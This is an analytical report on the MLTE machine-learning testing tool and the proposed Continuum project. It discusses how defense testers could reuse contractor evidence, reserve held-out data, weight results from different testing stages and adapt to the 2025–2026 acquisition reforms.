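Brower-Sinning and colleagues give a fuller account in the paper that introduced the garden. Several modeling teams had adopted MLTE at an organization that builds mostly computer vision and prediction models for systems used in the field. Many of its models were failing during integration, testing and operation, and its staff blamed the lack of a systematic way to test them. The staff also often worked from very vague requirements and had to make assumptions about the system and its operating conditions.

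According to the paper, developers and product owners said that MLTE forced data scientists to think beyond accuracy and revealed more of the important requirements. They said it also helped with writing and reusing test code, caught failures before production, and produced evidence that made the models more trustworthy.

All of this is plausible, but it is weak evidence. The paper mentions fewer failures in production in its introduction, but it doesn't give the failure rates before and after MLTE, the number of teams or models, or any comparison with teams that worked without MLTE. An organization with so many failing models might have improved with any systematic testing process. MLTE's developers also report the feedback themselves, without explaining how they collected it, so it doesn't replace the interview study that Maffey and colleagues promised in 2023.

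The paper doesn't name the organization. If it is AI2C, the paper and the slides describe the same user, and that user helped build the tool. AI2C's staff could ask a colleague when something confused them, or change the software, while a team elsewhere has to rely on the documentation.

SEI and AI2C researchers discussed MLTE in the Software Engineering Institute's March 2025 podcast *Improving Machine Learning Test and Evaluation with MLTE*. The episode's description recommends MLTE to organizations across the Department of Defense but doesn't name one that has adopted it. All the published accounts of MLTE in use seem to come from people who worked on it. But anyone can download the software without telling the SEI, so it may have users who have never written about it.

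### Three stages of defense testing

AI2C tests models that it develops itself. When the military buys a model from a company, the model traditionally goes through three stages of testing, shown here for a hypothetical model that finds vehicles in drone video:

| Stage | Who tests | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | The company that builds the model | Is the model ready to deliver? | How many vehicles does it find in the company's own video? |
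| Developmental testing | Government testers | Do the parts and the whole system meet their technical requirements? | Does the model run fast enough on the drone's computer? |
| Operational testing | Government testers, with soldiers using the system | Does the system work in realistic missions? | Can a unit find vehicles at dusk, in dust and under time pressure? |

Lewis describes the organizations responsible for these stages as segregated and disconnected. As a result, operational testers may not know which conditions the contractor tested, and the contractor may not know which conditions soldiers will face.

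A fault in the model causes the most delay when testers first find it in the operational test. Suppose the soldiers discover that the model misses most vehicles at dusk because the contractor trained it on daytime video. The contractor might need three months to film and label new video and retrain the model. Repeating the first two stages might take another two months, and the next opening at the test range might be three months after that. The fault would then delay the drone by eight months. If the contractor had found it before delivery, it would have needed only the first three months to fix the model.

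Faults can also appear late because a model meets its own requirement while the system falls short of what its users need. Niblick and Bauer (2024), in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Small-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe a case at the Army Test and Evaluation Command, where both work. Their team built a tool that locates explosions by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors. The users needed locations accurate to 10 meters. In an early experiment, the team aimed to time each explosion to within 30 milliseconds on average, roughly the time sound takes to travel 10 meters.

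The experiment succeeded, but the timing target corresponded to a 10-meter error only under otherwise perfect conditions. The tool also had to match sounds from the same explosion across different sensors, which was much harder than the team expected. A contractor who delivered only the timing result would have reported a success, and government testers would have discovered the matching problem later.

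### Continuum: passing evidence from stage to stage

The Software Engineering Institute describes MLTE as part of an effort to establish integrated testing of machine learning throughout the Department of Defense. For this effort, Lewis plans a project named Continuum, which would extend MLTE across all three stages.

Under the plan, the stakeholders negotiate requirements at the start of a project, and the contractor tests the model against scenarios and data that reflect real operations. The contractor then delivers its tests and evidence with the model. Government testers rerun the tests and add their own, and the results from both stages help operational testers decide what to examine first. For the drone, the contractor might deliver a Test Case for video filmed at dusk. Government testers could run it on the drone's own computer and add a test for fog.

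The explosion-locating tool shows how earlier results could guide an operational test, although Niblick and Bauer don't mention MLTE. Midway through development, the tool's average error was unacceptable but its median error was close to the requirement, which suggested that a minority of bad cases was raising the average. The team compared conditions and found that the tool met the requirement for explosions on the ground but not for those in the air. The users decided that a tool for ground explosions alone was still worth having. An MLTE Test Case with a single passing condition on the average would have recorded only a failure, so developers should write separate Test Cases for conditions in which performance may differ.

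The same study also shows how earlier results could mislead an operational tester. Weather had no significant effect on the tool's accuracy, but the data came from days that the command would normally choose for tests, and the command could avoid bad weather. A tester who left weather out of the next round of tests because of this result would have little evidence of how accurate the tool is in a storm. Earlier evidence can justify skipping an operational test only for conditions that the earlier testers covered.

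Continuum also requires work beyond MLTE's 2024 features. Lewis planned to extend the Test Catalog to cover data quality and more qualities that matter to the military, and to produce evidence in forms that other organizations could use. Her team would then work with military developers and testers to introduce the process and measure its effects, and with policy offices to make it possible to share the necessary information. The list of data qualities was still missing in 2026. This gap is significant because the drone's failure at dusk began with its training data.

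Lewis measures success by "time to value", the time from the end of developmental testing, when the government decides that a system is ready, to the end of operational testing, when the system has passed every test. She expects Continuum to shorten this period by removing unnecessary operational tests and reducing the need to repair faults found during operational testing. Her slides include no starting value or target, and the SEI doesn't seem to have published any results since.

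Time to value could also exaggerate the benefit. If the drone's contractor finds the dusk problem before delivery, time to value falls by eight months, but the soldiers receive the drone only five months sooner, because the contractor still spends three months on new video. It would also fall if testers tested less. The SEI could guard against both problems by reporting the total length of each project and the number of faults that soldiers find after testing.

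### When can testers trust a contractor's evidence?

Continuum saves work only if government testers can rely on what the contractor sends them. The contractor wants the model to pass, and it may choose the test data and write the code that scores the results. Even an honest contractor can make mistakes in either task.

Rerunning the contractor's tests could expose an invented score or a problem with the government's hardware, but it can't reveal that the tests were too easy. Suppose the drone's model must find 90% of vehicles, and 60% of the vehicles in the contractor's test video also appear in the training data by accident. If the model finds 98% of the vehicles it has seen before and 80% of new ones, it scores about 91% and passes. A government tester who runs the same test on the same video will also get 91%, even though the model falls short of the requirement on new vehicles.

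Testers can discover that only with video the contractor has never had. If the video shows 400 vehicles, the model will find about 320 of them, or 80 percent. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the model clearly misses the requirement. The SEI also has a tool that checks a developer's code for overlap between training and test data, but government testers can use it only if the contractor hands over that code.

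Before Continuum, defense researchers had already recommended reserving data. In *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), MITRE, a research organization that supports the Pentagon's developmental test office, advises programs to protect their data and reserve key parts of it. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began a civilian version of the idea, offering voluntary tests of AI models on data that developers can't see. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

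Reserved data has to match the model's purpose, and a typical sample doesn't always do that. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that many military systems must work well in very rare situations, for which a representative dataset may be counterproductive. If one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, a typical sample of 400 vehicles contains about four. Testers who need to know whether the model mistakes ambulances for military trucks should collect many more examples.

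Reserved data also becomes a less reliable test if the contractor learns its score after every attempt, so the testers should limit the number of attempts or replace some of the video between attempts.

The government also needs a legal right to the evidence. The guidebook says the contract determines how much of the training data the government can see, and contractors may regard synthetic data and model details as valuable intellectual property. It suggests that a program could ask for bids with different levels of sharing, while testers estimate how much time and money each level would save. The contract should also cover the test data, the model's outputs and the scoring code, which MLTE's stored evidence may leave out.

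MLTE's Test Suites contain executable code, so government testers would also have to inspect each one or open it on an isolated computer, which would use up some of the time Continuum is supposed to save.

Evaluators must still decide how much weight to give even trustworthy evidence. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) reports that its researchers developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractor, developmental, operational and live fire tests and from simulation. Bayesian methods update earlier evidence with new observations, and analysts can give less weight to less reliable sources.

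Whether a model passes can depend on the weights, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the contractor's model finds 930 of 1,000 vehicles in the contractor's video and 85 of 100 in the government's reserved video. If every vehicle counts equally, the combined score is about 92% and the model passes the 90% requirement. If each of the contractor's vehicles counts one-tenth as much, the combined score is 89% and the model fails. The government's data alone can't show whether the model meets the requirement, because with only 100 vehicles the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 92%.

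The testers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results. They should also investigate the gap between 93% and 85% before combining the two figures. If the two sets of video were equally difficult, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The contractor's video may be easier or may overlap with the training data, and the testers cannot determine which by choosing weights.

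### Defense Department guidance and tools

The guidebook and Continuum both aim to bring testers in early, so that fewer problems appear late in development, and to use information from the contractor to reduce later testing. The guidebook says that a record of a model's performance during development can indicate how the model will behave in untested conditions. MLTE could supply part of that record, since it stores results for each version of a model.

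In other respects the guidebook is broader. It advises testers to examine how a contractor separates training data from test data, and to consider paying for instruments that record why a system made a decision, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail elsewhere. It also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which don't specify whether the comparison is with the average person or the best. This warning applies to MLTE, whose sample card uses human performance as a baseline, but a team can avoid the problem by recording whose performance was measured.

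MITRE's slides describe the documents most similar to MLTE's. An evaluation card records how testers plan to evaluate a model and what they find, and other cards cover the model and its data. Testers review these cards throughout development and check that they are correct. The slides still call for formal developmental and operational tests after the model's own tests, so the cards inform those tests but don't replace them.

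The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of data and AI across the Defense Department, has its own guidance and tools. Its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, describe guidance meant to get working testers without AI expertise 80 to 90% of the way to a solution. Its resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, links to four frameworks, which cover AI models, their integration into systems, their interaction with people, and operational testing.

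MLTE helps most with models and their integration, and less with how people interact with a system. The guidebook describes the dangers of users trusting a system too much or too little. The drone's model could pass every Test Case and still be of little use if tired operators ignore its alerts, so the military still has to test the drone with soldiers, however good the contractor's evidence is.

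The same web page lists the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that provides products for testing models and making the tests reproducible and traceable. JATIC and MLTE overlap on traceability, but a team could use them together, for example by wrapping a JATIC tool in a Test Case. Stakeholders would still use the Negotiation Card to decide which qualities to test and what score is good enough.

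None of this makes MLTE mandatory. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's page doesn't list it, and the guidebook's sections on contracting and requirements don't mention it. The guidebook couldn't require it, because, as Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, the Department's instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it. A program would have to use MLTE only if an instruction, a manual or its own contract required it.

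*Mapping Between DATAWorks talks and DOTE Strategy Implementation Plan* (2024), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists a talk on MLTE among conference talks related to the office's strategy. This shows that officials have noticed the tool, but it is far from an endorsement. The second edition of the guidebook may be a better opportunity for MLTE. Jordan and Sparrow invite suggestions for it from practitioners and plan new material on generative AI, reinforcement learning and risk management. MLTE's developers would have a stronger case for inclusion if they could offer results from Continuum.

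### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Defense acquisition has been under pressure to speed up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in June 2025 that 79 major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities, up from 10 years in 2019. Many programs still developed their systems in a slow, linear sequence.

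In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, who leads the Department of Defense (now called the Department of War), announced a reorganization of the offices that buy weapons. Soldier Systems' *Acquisition Reform Means a Focus on Warfighter Success* (2026) reports that program managers now answer directly to portfolio acquisition executives, each of whom is the only official accountable for the results of a group of programs. This could help MLTE spread without a Department-wide rule, because one executive could require tests and evidence in the contracts for many programs. But an executive under pressure to deliver quickly might accept weak evidence.

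The Army has since made changes to its testing that closely resemble Continuum. In *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, Gaydon and Barrett (2026) write that "testing costs too much and takes too long" and that the sequence of contractor, developmental and operational tests no longer meets the Army's needs. Gaydon commands the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and Barrett is technical director of its new evaluation organization. The command now accepts "all suitable data from any source", including vendors, and has merged its evaluation center with its operational test command. It also has a test specialist working with each of the Army's six portfolio acquisition executives.

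Lewis had asked for much of this in 2024, and it removes one obstacle to Continuum because a contractor's results can now count toward the Army's evaluation. But Gaydon and Barrett don't explain how evaluators decide which data is suitable. MLTE could help by showing which requirement a result belongs to and what counted as passing, but evaluators would still need reserved data to check the result. They also can't leave the judgment to the vendor, because the command promises independent assessments. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, makes the same promise in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

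The reforms also make time to value harder to use as Continuum's measure. The measure assumes that operational testing begins after developmental testing ends, and that soldiers benefit once operational testing is over. Gaydon and Barrett's main example is the SGT STOUT, an armored vehicle with air defense missiles. Developmental testing began in 2020, and four units received early versions in 2022. The command observed soldiers using them in exercises in 2024, to inform a decision on full production planned for fiscal year 2026. The soldiers had the vehicle long before testing ended, so Lewis's time-to-value measure would misstate how long they waited for it. For programs like this one, the SEI could instead measure the time from the start of a project until the first unit can use the system, and count the model faults that soldiers were the first to find.
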